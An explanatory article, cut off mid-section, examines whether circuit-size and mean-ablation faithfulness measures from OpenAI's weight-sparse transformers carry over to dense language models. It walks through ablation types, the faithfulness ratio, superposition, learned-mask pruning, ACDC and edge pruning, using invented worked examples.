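# Whether circuit size and faithfulness measures from sparse models carry over to dense language models

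## Circuits, ablation and the question of transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out the computations inside it. Much of the effort goes into finding circuits, which are sets of parts within a network that together carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains. They also count the circuit's parts, because smaller circuits are easier to understand.

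Ordinary language models are dense, meaning training doesn't limit how many of their internal connections are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained weight-sparse models, in which most connections are exactly zero. They found circuits in them roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text about as well. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to catch up. People will therefore keep using dense models, so it matters whether circuit size and the switch-off test mean the same thing in them.

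### How a transformer predicts text

Today's language models are built on a design called the transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. At each token's position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each entry in the list is a channel. Most of the models that Gao and colleagues trained have 2,048 channels. The list starts as the token's embedding, a stored set of numbers. Each layer in turn reads from the list and adds its result back in. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the whole stream as a shared communication channel. Because every layer writes to the same running sum, removing one component can change what all later components receive.

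Layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and a head computes three kinds of short lists of numbers from the stream: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies to the current position. Queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and values determine what it copies, a division that *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) sets out in matrix form. In the quote-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found, the key marks the position of the opening quote and the value carries its type, single or double.

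The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies its input channels by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that mostly blocks negative values. The output is the neuron's activation, and further weights determine how much of it goes to each channel.

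Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the whole list to a standard size. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this step to setting an audio signal to a standard level. The scaling factor depends on the entire list, so deleting one large contribution makes all the others larger, which complicates experiments that switch parts off.

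After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy loss measures how good the prediction was by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 86% gives about 0.15 and 50% gives 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average of this loss over general text. For a task with one right and one wrong answer, many researchers instead use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus that of the wrong one.

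### Nodes, edges and circuits

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph whose nodes are pieces of the computation and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small, a dense model, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, when a sentence introduces Mary and John and continues with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task.

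A head is a coarse unit made of many channels and weights. Gao and colleagues use much smaller nodes, each of which is a single neuron, a single attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value), or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight joining two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, therefore has three nodes and two edges. The whole quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Counts of 26 heads and 12 nodes are therefore barely comparable. Counting methods differ even when neurons are the unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues keep or remove a node at all positions at once.

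A mask is a list with one keep-or-remove decision for each node. The kept nodes and the edges among them form the candidate circuit.

### Three ways to switch a node off

Removing, or ablating, a node means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the node's average over some dataset (mean ablation), or its value on a different input (resample ablation). For example, if a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 6 and 2 on four inputs, ablating it on the third input replaces the 6 with 0 under zero ablation, with the mean of 2 under mean ablation, and with 0 or 2 under resample ablation, depending on which other input is used.

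| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Resample ablation (one possible draw) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

After zero or mean ablation, downstream components can't use this neuron to distinguish input 3 from the others. But mean ablation raises the neuron's activation to 2 on inputs 1 and 2, where it was off. Resample ablation uses only values the neuron actually takes and preserves its variability, but the variation no longer depends on the current input.

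*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a model. If a later component works properly only when it receives about 2 units from a neuron, then 2 acts as a fixed offset, and zero ablation removes it along with the neuron's information. Wang and colleagues raised this possibility after zero ablation gave them noisy results. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was the harsher method, since the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

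Mean ablation avoids that problem, but it requires choosing a dataset to supply the average. Averaging removes information that varies across the dataset and keeps information that stays constant. In the Mary-and-John sentences, one name always appears twice. Averaging over those sentences would have left that fact, which is half the solution, available to the model, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) averages over the task's own data, separately for each token position. Gao and colleagues average over the pretraining data. All three methods are called mean ablation, but they remove different information.

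*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation test, including the replacement value, how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

### Scoring a circuit

That last choice separates sufficiency from necessity. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and necessary if ablating only the circuit makes the model fail. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the quote-closing circuit is both.

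Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name when the usual heads are removed, so a circuit of the usual heads could be sufficient without being necessary. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm to the model's performance on this task. The first layer is necessary, but it is not a circuit for the task by itself.

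For dense models the usual score for sufficiency is a ratio that Marks and colleagues define as

F = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

Here m is average performance on the task, C is the circuit with everything else mean-ablated, M is the full model, and "empty" is the model with every node ablated. Marks and colleagues interpret m(empty) as the performance of a model that has information about the task in general but none about the particular input. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 1 for the empty one and 3.4 for the circuit, then F = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the performance the model gains from the particular input. The same formula measures completeness when applied to everything except the circuit, and the result should be close to 0. If the logit difference without the circuit is 1.3, the score is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, so a little of the behaviour comes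 from outside the circuit.

F can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage, though it can look like one. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.07 for one circuit in a Gemma model and 3.48 for another in the much smaller Pythia-70m. A value above 1 means that the circuit favours the measured answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when ablation removes components that make that answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that do this to the correct name. Changing the ablation method also changes both m(C) and m(empty), so an F value means little unless the method is reported with it.

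Most authors call F "faithfulness", but in its fuller sense the word means the degree to which a circuit reflects what the full model computes. A set of nodes could get the right answer through a computation that the full model never performs, and F would not detect the difference.

Gao and colleagues shrink each circuit as far as they can while keeping its task loss at a fixed target, normally 0.15 for every model, rather than using F. Circuits that meet the same target can differ in F. For example, if the empty circuit has a task loss of 0.69 in two models, and the full models have losses of 0.05 and 0.14, a circuit with a loss of 0.15 has an F of about 0.84 in the better model and 0.98 in the worse one.

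### Superposition and the kinds of sparsity

Weight-sparse training is motivated by the theory that dense models are hard to interpret because of superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether the text is inside a quotation. In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons or channels, so each feature is spread over several units and each unit takes part in several features.

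In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once and later steps can filter out weak signals. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

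Superposition complicates the search for circuits in a dense model in two ways. One cannot tell from a single neuron's activation which of its features is present. Keeping one feature intact also requires keeping many neurons, each of which carries parts of unrelated features, and this makes the circuit larger. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that a dense network is a noisy simulation of a much larger sparse one. If they are right, weight-sparse training might produce something like the larger network directly. The toy results do not establish that, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn.

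"Sparse" has several other uses in this field. Weight sparsity is a permanent property of the network, because a zero weight is zero on every input. Activation sparsity means that most units are at zero on a given input, though a different set may be active on the next. The models of Gao and colleagues have both. About 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest of them, compared with about 1 activation in 4. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, but they are not weight-sparse, because almost every weight in every sub-network is nonzero. Post-training pruning sets weights to zero in a finished dense model, but that model learned its computations without having to keep its weights sparse.

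### Three meanings of "carry over"

Whether the findings on sparse models carry over to dense ones is really three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

Circuit sizes are comparable if the same procedure, run on sparse and dense models, gives sizes that belong on one scale. The definitions alone give reason to doubt that it does. Gao and colleagues mainly measure size by counting edges, where an edge is any nonzero weight. Ten neurons that read the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model and may have a dozen in a sparse one, whatever the neurons do. Counts of residual channels may not be comparable either. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no privileged axes. One could rotate it, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different channels. A count of channels in such a model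 therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes.

The test is valid for dense models only if passing it supports the same conclusion as it does in sparse ones. When a few nodes in a sparse model can perform a task with every other node fixed at its mean, the natural interpretation is that the model does the task with those nodes. But in a dense model, thousands of ablated units still feed constants into the remaining ones, and real text may never produce that combination of activations. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness even in their sparse models. How much worse it is in dense models is an empirical question.

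Correspondence is the question of whether a circuit from a sparse model describes what a dense model does. Two networks with equal loss can close the same quotation by different steps, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Gao and colleagues treat the question as open. They write that it would be valuable to gain confidence that the circuits in the two kinds of model are analogous, and they offer preliminary experiments with bridges, which are trained maps that translate activations from one model to the other. Establishing correspondence would not settle the other two questions. A sparse circuit might describe a dense model's method correctly even if pruning the dense model directly gave a bloated or misleading circuit, and circuit sizes could be comparable between models that work in quite different ways.

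## How pruning with mean ablation isolates a minimal circuit

Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model and, for each of 20 small tasks, search it for the fewest nodes that can do the task while every other node is fixed at its mean activation. They run the same search on dense models, so the difference in circuit size between the two kinds of model depends partly on how well the search works in each.

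### Training a model with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 in design and were trained only on Python code, which Gao and colleagues generated with two earlier OpenAI models. They made 10 billion of the 35 billion tokens simple and repetitive, hoping this would make interesting circuits easier to observe in small models.

In each training step, an optimiser first adjusts every weight a little to reduce the loss, as usual. The training procedure then keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each weight matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix had the entries 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 and could keep two, it would keep 0.9 and −0.5. The optimiser still computes adjustments for the zeroed entries, so a zeroed weight can return if its next adjustment makes it larger in absolute value than one of the kept weights.

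Gao and colleagues keep all the weights at the start of training, then steadily reduce the number kept, to as few as 1 in 1,000. The reduction takes the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Because the limit is a fixed count, they can widen a model without adding connections, which leaves each neuron with fewer. A neuron with few connections can't spread one concept over many channels, which is the main reason to expect smaller circuits.

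A similar rule limits activations while the model runs. At each node location, it keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helps, but too much worsens the trade-off between circuit size and pretraining loss.

The model keeps one dense part, a table that adds to the logits based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs. The pruning masks leave this table on. The table can't help with tasks whose two versions end in the same token, such as the quotation-mark task.

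### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

Gao and colleagues wrote the 20 tasks by hand. In each task, the model predicts the next token in a piece of Python code where only two answers are plausible. The examples come in pairs with opposite answers. In the quotation-mark task, the paired examples differ only in whether the string opens with a single or a double quote.

| Task | What the model has to predict |
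|---|---|
| `single_double_quote` | Whether a string closes with a single or a double quote |
| `bracket_counting` | Whether a list closes with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested |
| `set_or_string` | Whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable, depending on whether it holds a set or a string |
| `class_init` | Which variable name to copy after the equals sign in a line such as `self.x = x` |
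| `with_open` | Whether the code opens a file for reading or for writing, judging by the file's name |
| `lambda_func` | Whether a colon or a bracket comes next, depending on which of two ways the code uses to define a function |

A circuit passes if its average task loss is at most 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right token, but a circuit can pass while doing much worse on some prompts. For example, nine prompts at 99% and a tenth at 25% also give an average loss of about 0.15, and if there are only two plausible answers, the model would probably get the tenth prompt wrong.

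### A search small enough to do by hand

In a tiny model with, say, four nodes, we could try every mask. Node A is a key channel that marks the position of the opening quote. B and C carry the quote type, C slightly more clearly, and D is a neuron that weakly indicates the answer. The table lists an invented task loss for each of the 16 masks, with the nodes outside the mask set to their mean activations.

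| Number of nodes kept | Task loss for each choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | A 0.69, B 0.50, C 0.48, D 0.66 |
| 2 | AB 0.17, **AC 0.12**, AD 0.66, BC 0.45, BD 0.47, CD 0.44 |
| 3 | ABC 0.09, ABD 0.08, ACD 0.07, BCD 0.40 |
| 4 | ABCD 0.05 |

With no nodes kept, the model performs at chance between the two answers, which gives a loss of 0.69. Five masks meet the target loss of 0.15, and the smallest, AC, is the minimal circuit. It leaves out B, even though B carries the quote type and contributes to the task in the full model. The search looks for the fewest nodes that can do the task, so it tends to remove those the model uses as a backup or refinement.

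The result also depends on the target. At 0.10, three different circuits tie for smallest, with three nodes each. At 0.20, both AB and AC would pass, and we couldn't choose between them by size alone.

### Learning the mask

Testing every possible mask is infeasible in a real model. A model with the usual 2,048 residual channels and 8 layers has 65,536 reads and writes before counting neurons or attention channels, and the number of possible masks over those reads and writes has nearly 20,000 digits. Gao and colleagues therefore freeze the model's weights and learn a mask by gradient descent.

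The pruning method places a gate at every node. Some gates come right after the normalisation step, where a layer reads from the residual stream, and others at the end of each layer, just before it adds its result back. The rest are on the neurons' activations and on the queries, keys and values. Each gate has the same setting for every prompt and token position, so a neuron that the task needs at a single position stays on everywhere.

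Each gate has an adjustable number τ between −1 and 1. If x is the node's activation and μ is its mean over the pretraining data, the gated node passes on

h(τ) · x + (1 − h(τ)) · μ

Here h is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 when τ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The node is therefore either fully on or fully ablated, with nothing in between. Training adjusts the gates to minimise

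task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ is a price per node. It starts at 0.0001, so a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than that. In the four-node example, a price of 0.06 selects AC, with a total of 0.12 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.24. A price of 0.04 selects ACD instead, and a price of 0.30 removes every node, because guessing has become cheaper than paying for a circuit.

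The step function creates a difficulty for gradient descent, which works by checking how the objective responds to a tiny change in each number. A tiny change in τ usually changes nothing, because the gate stays on or stays off. Gao and colleagues get around this by using the step function to run the model and pretending, only when they compute gradients, that the gate is a smooth S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). The substitute gradient is biased, but it gives each gate a direction in which to move. Working it through for one node gives

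gradient for τ ≈ s′(τ) · [(x − μ) · g + λ]

where s′ is the slope of the smooth curve, and g is the rate at which the task loss rises as the node's output rises. The product (x − μ) · g, added up over all token positions and averaged over prompts, estimates how much the loss would change if the node had its real activation instead of its mean. When the real activation lowers the loss by more than λ, the bracket is negative and gradient descent pushes τ up, towards keeping the node. Otherwise it pushes τ down. Ablated nodes receive this signal too, so a node that the search removed too early can come back.

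### From a learned mask to a circuit size

The learned mask rarely meets the target exactly, so Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes by bisection. For example, if a circuit of 400 nodes meets the target and one of 200 fails, they try 300 next, and each further try halves the remaining interval. The final count sometimes differs substantially from the count after training.

Gao and colleagues also correct the circuit's confidence by fitting a scale and a shift to its final logits. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities are too high or too low for how often they are right. Suppose a circuit always gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, but only by 1. Its probability on the right answer is then 73%, which gives a loss of 0.31 and fails the test. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the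 same nodes now pass. A circuit can therefore pass even if its confidence before the correction differs from the full model's. They write that it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

The search has eight settings, including λ, the learning rate and the steepness of the smooth curve. An automatic tuner called CARBS chooses them separately for each combination of model and task, using 32 rounds of 8 pruning runs. This takes 256 runs per task, or 5,120 for one model on all 20 tasks. Results are generally poor in the first rounds and improve greatly towards the end.

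"Minimal" means the smallest circuit the search found, and the true minimum may be smaller. If 256 search runs come closer to the true minimum in a sparse model than in a dense one, the measured gap in circuit size will be too large. Tuning the pruning separately for each model reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

The search prunes nodes, but the reported size is the number of edges between the surviving nodes, including edges that contribute nothing to the task. The search penalizes two ten-node circuits equally for size, even if one has 12 edges and the other has 40. Gao and colleagues prune nodes because it is computationally simpler, but say that pruning edges directly would be ideal.

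A model's overall circuit size is the geometric mean of its edge counts over the 20 tasks. A few very large circuits influence this mean less than they would an ordinary average. For circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary average is 370.

### The circuit for closing a string

The quote-closing circuit is the clearest result of this procedure. It uses one MLP layer at the start of the model and one attention head in layer 10. Two residual channels carry the embeddings of the opening tokens, one for the single quote and one for the double quote. Each feeds its own neuron in the MLP layer, and both neurons write to the same two other channels. Their contributions have the same sign on the first of these channels and opposite signs on the second. If an active neuron contributes 1 unit, the first channel receives the same value for either quote type,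 and the second receives 1 for one type and -1 for the other.

| Token | Double-quote neuron | Single-quote neuron | Quote detector (sum) | Quote type (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attention head reads the detector channel as its key and the type channel as its value. At the end of the string, its query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, the only earlier position with a high key, and copies the type from there. The head writes the copied value to a final residual channel, where a positive number favours a closing double quote and a negative number favours a closing single quote.

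Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes and 9 edges in the circuit. Six nodes are in the MLP layer (two reads, two neurons and two writes) and six are in the attention head (two reads, a query, a key, a value and one write). Two edges lead into the neurons and four lead out of them. The other three edges connect the detector channel to the key, the type channel to the value, and the value to the output channel. The query needs no incoming edge because it doesn't depend on the input. Setting the query to a constant on all the pretraining data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

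The output channel behaves the same way outside the task. Across the pretraining data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they picked an unusually clean example. The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit by tracing edges alone, without task data.

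This circuit is far from typical. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. This included deleting nodes that the algorithm had failed to remove, so the count of 12 is partly the result of manual pruning. Even in the sparse models, average circuit sizes over all 20 tasks are in the hundreds or thousands of edges.

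The bracket-counting circuit is more typical. Its simplified drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues rescaled two nodes to make up for parts they considered redundant, which let them describe the circuit completely at that size. They caution that rescaling freely can hide superposition, and they checked its effect on pretraining loss before accepting it here.

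### Earlier ways of finding circuits

The pruning step derives from a method for testing what linguistic information a model contains. The usual approach was to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. If the probe could label parts of speech, for instance, the activations presumably contained that information, but a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead froze the weights of Google's early language model BERT and learned which weights to set to zero so that the remaining network could do the task with a simple output layer on top.

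Each of their masks is a random number between 0 and 1, and training can shift its distribution towards either end. Because the number varies smoothly, training can use ordinary gradients instead of a substitute. Gao and colleagues tried a similar technique for pruning, but it did not perform as well as their own method.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents a different approach, an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the full model and works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time by replacing what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. ACDC makes the removal permanent if the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted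 from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had identified by hand.

A weakness of removing parts one by one is that the result can depend on the order. In the four-node example, suppose we keep deleting nodes as long as the loss stays at or below 0.15. Deleting B and then D leaves AC. Deleting C first leaves ABD, and deleting any of those nodes would raise the loss above 0.15, so the search stops with one node more than the minimum. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

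*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) combined the two ideas by learning masks for edges. In an ordinary transformer, every layer reads the same running sum, so one layer cannot exclude an earlier component's output while another layer still uses it. The paper's implementation stores each component's output separately, so every later component can have its own mask over those outputs. Reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone was difficult, but adding a mask for each node helped by removing many edges at once.

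The method also works on larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, a dense model with 13 billion weights, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit that evaluated true-or-false expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit has 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges, but each edge joins whole attention heads or MLP layers, so the count isn't comparable with the 9 edges of the quote-closing circuit.

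| Method | What it removes | What replaces the removed part | What it tries to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Weights, neurons or whole matrices | Zero | Correct answers |
| Conmy and colleagues | Edges between heads and MLP layers | Value on a corrupted prompt | The full model's probabilities |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Edges between heads and MLP layers | Value on a corrupted prompt | The full model's probabilities |
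| Gao and colleagues | Neurons, attention channels, reads and writes | Mean over pretraining data | Correct answers |

The last column matters for faithfulness. If the full model assigns 60% probability to the right answer on some prompt, a circuit that assigns it 95% scores badly on KL divergence, because its output differs from the model's. Under the objective Gao and colleagues use, the same circuit scores better than one that reproduces the 60%.

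### Why learned masks beat ranking

Attribution methods need much less compute than any of these searches. They use gradients in the intact model to estimate how much each part matters, then keep the parts with the highest scores. Gao and colleagues found that their learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution did at every loss target.

Bhaskar and colleagues had found a similar advantage in a dense model, GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, they used 200 examples to search for circuits with each method, and compared circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for learned edge masks, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution. Attribution took 21 seconds, learned masks 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours.

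The four-node example shows how ranking can fail. In the full model, deleting A raises the loss by 0.35, D by 0.04, C by 0.03 and B by 0.02. B and C score low because each can compensate for the other's removal. Keeping the top two nodes, A and D, gives a loss of 0.66, which is barely better than guessing. Ranking needs three nodes to reach the target, although two are enough. A learned mask avoids this failure because it recomputes the scores as nodes are removed, and C's score rises sharply once B is gone.

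Learned masks are effective because they are flexible, but this also makes their results harder to trust. Cao and colleagues checked this by running their search on copies of BERT in which they had replaced all the weights above the word embeddings with random values. The score for identifying which words in a sentence depend on which fell from 87 to 54. The score for identifying parts of speech fell only from 93 to 88, partly because the embeddings alone contain a lot of information about a word's type. These scores also depend on the trained output layer, so they are not due to the masks alone.

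Conmy and colleagues removed the output layer when they adapted the method, but still found that learned masks could partly fit networks whose weights they had reset. This effect was clear with zero ablation and weaker with corrupted prompts. They concluded that mask learning is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the same concern about pruning in weight-sparse models.

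## The case for one yardstick across sparse and dense models

In a paper released in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gao and colleagues use circuit size as a single scale for sparse and dense models. Their main claim, that weight-sparse training produces smaller circuits, depends on that scale. One reason to accept it is that they ran the same procedure on both kinds of model. They also argue that when mean ablation goes wrong, it usually makes circuits look too large. A separate study of individual weights, which uses no circuits or task-specific masks, also finds sparse models easier to interpret.

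### The sixteenfold difference

The main experiment compares one sparse model and one dense model with the same pretraining loss. For each task, Gao and colleagues searched both models for the smallest circuit that reached a target task loss, then averaged the sizes over the tasks. They repeated this for a range of targets, plotted from 0.5 nats (a probability of about 61% on the right token) to 0.002 nats (about 99.8%). The sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges at any target.

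Matching the models on pretraining loss matters because better models tend to have larger circuits. When Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models on more tokens, the pretraining loss improved but the circuits generally grew. Comparing a weak sparse model with a strong dense one would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of sparsity.

Varying the target matters because a single target could favour one of the models. A sparse model might perform a task roughly with few nodes but need many more to do it precisely. Its advantage would then shrink at stricter targets, but the measured ratio stays about the same. Gao and colleagues could also make circuits as accurate as they wanted by allowing more edges, so the comparison isn't limited to rough versions of each behaviour.

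The tasks, the definition of an edge and the tuning procedure are the same for both models. Gao and colleagues stress that their circuits are global, so the edge count for either model can't be lowered by using a different circuit for each prompt.

Counting edges the same way in sparse and dense models also makes practical sense, because a complete explanation of a circuit, down to its weights, must account for every edge. Explaining a circuit with 16,000 edges means covering 16 times as many items as explaining one with 1,000, whether the extra edges reflect a more complicated method or the same method spread over more weights. On this reading, circuit size measures the length of a complete description in terms of weights, which is meaningful for any network.

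The factor of 16 is an average, and individual tasks could differ widely from it. Gao and colleagues normally use the geometric mean. The ratio between two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tasks. The table shows this with invented sizes for three tasks.

| | Edges in sparse circuit | Edges in dense circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
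| Task 2 | 50 | 800 | 16 |
| Task 3 | 400 | 25,600 | 64 |
| Geometric mean | 58 | 936 | 16 |
| Ordinary average | 153 | 8,813 | 57 |

The geometric mean counts each task's ratio equally, so one enormous dense circuit can't produce a result of 16 on its own, as it could with an ordinary average. The result can still be 16 when sparsity helps very little on some tasks.

The plotted comparison also involves only one pair of models, so it can't show how much the ratio would vary with another pair. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results outside OpenAI, but disputes that the circuits are faithful.

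### Removing the circuit instead of everything else

Pruning shows that a circuit is sufficient, but the full model might normally do the task with other nodes. Suppose a model closes quotations with one set of nodes, and the search finds a second set that could do the same task but usually contributes little. The second set would pass the pruning test, but ablating it in the full model would barely change performance.

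Gao and colleagues checked for this with what they call inverse pruning. They ablated only the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. This severely impaired performance on the task, even though the circuit was a tiny fraction of the network. Ablating larger circuits, which perform the task better, did only slightly more damage than ablating smaller ones. This suggests that the small circuits already contain most of what the model needs for the task.

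This is good evidence that the model normally uses at least part of the circuit, but weaker evidence that it uses the whole circuit. If 20 nodes in a 100-node circuit were essential and the other 80 made no difference, removing all 100 would still ruin performance. Gao and colleagues also don't describe removing an equal number of other nodes for comparison, which would show how much of the damage is specific to the circuit.

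The paper doesn't say which models were used for this check, but it refers only to "our circuits" in a discussion of circuits from sparse models, so the result probably covers sparse models only. That leaves a gap in the case for a common scale, because a dense model may have several sets of nodes that can each do the same task, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. The size of a minimal circuit in such a model would be the size of the smallest of these sets, whereas in a sparse model there might be only one. Running inverse pruning on the dense model in the main experiment would help settle whether this happens.

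### Trading capability for smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues also measured how circuit size changes across a series of weight-sparse models. They varied the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and the total number of weights by widening the models while keeping the number of layers fixed. They plotted each model's pretraining loss, as a measure of capability, against its average circuit size. The best models form a frontier, along which greater capability requires larger circuits.

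| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Better | Generally larger |

Changing the number of nonzero weights trades capability against circuit size, but making the model wider improves both. OpenAI highlights this result in its summary because it suggests that models can sometimes have smaller circuits without losing capability.

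Width helps for two reasons. First, each neuron has fewer connections. A model 16 times as wide has about 256 times as many possible weights, but if the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, each neuron has on average a sixteenth as many connections.

The other reason is that training can choose where to put the connections, and a wider model offers more choices. Gao and colleagues note that the information needed to specify the positions of the nonzero weights grows roughly as

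L₀ × log N

where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number. For example, placing 1.9 million nonzero weights among 7.4 million positions takes about 3 bits per weight. Placing them among 1.9 billion positions takes about 11 bits per weight. The wider model can therefore express more with the same number of connections, which helps to explain why its capability improves too.

The frontier supports a common scale, though Gao and colleagues don't spell out how. A dense model is the limiting case of a series in which more and more weights are nonzero, and circuit size grows regularly along that series. If circuit size is a sensible measure when 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and still sensible at 1 in 4, there is no obvious point before 1 in 1 at which its meaning should suddenly change.

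This argument is suggestive, but a measure can also drift gradually. Denser models have more weights between the same number of nodes, so the edge count could rise smoothly along the series even if every model did the task in the same way.

Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to extend the frontier beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They warn that numbers from different plots are hard to compare because they ran many experiments at different times with slightly different settings. This affects the factor of 16 less, since it comes from a single plot. But dividing a dense circuit's size from the main experiment by a sparse circuit's size from the frontier plot would not give a reliable ratio.

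### Circuit size as a proxy

Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability and acknowledge that compact circuits don't fully capture what people mean by the word. They made two other measurements that help show how good a proxy it is.

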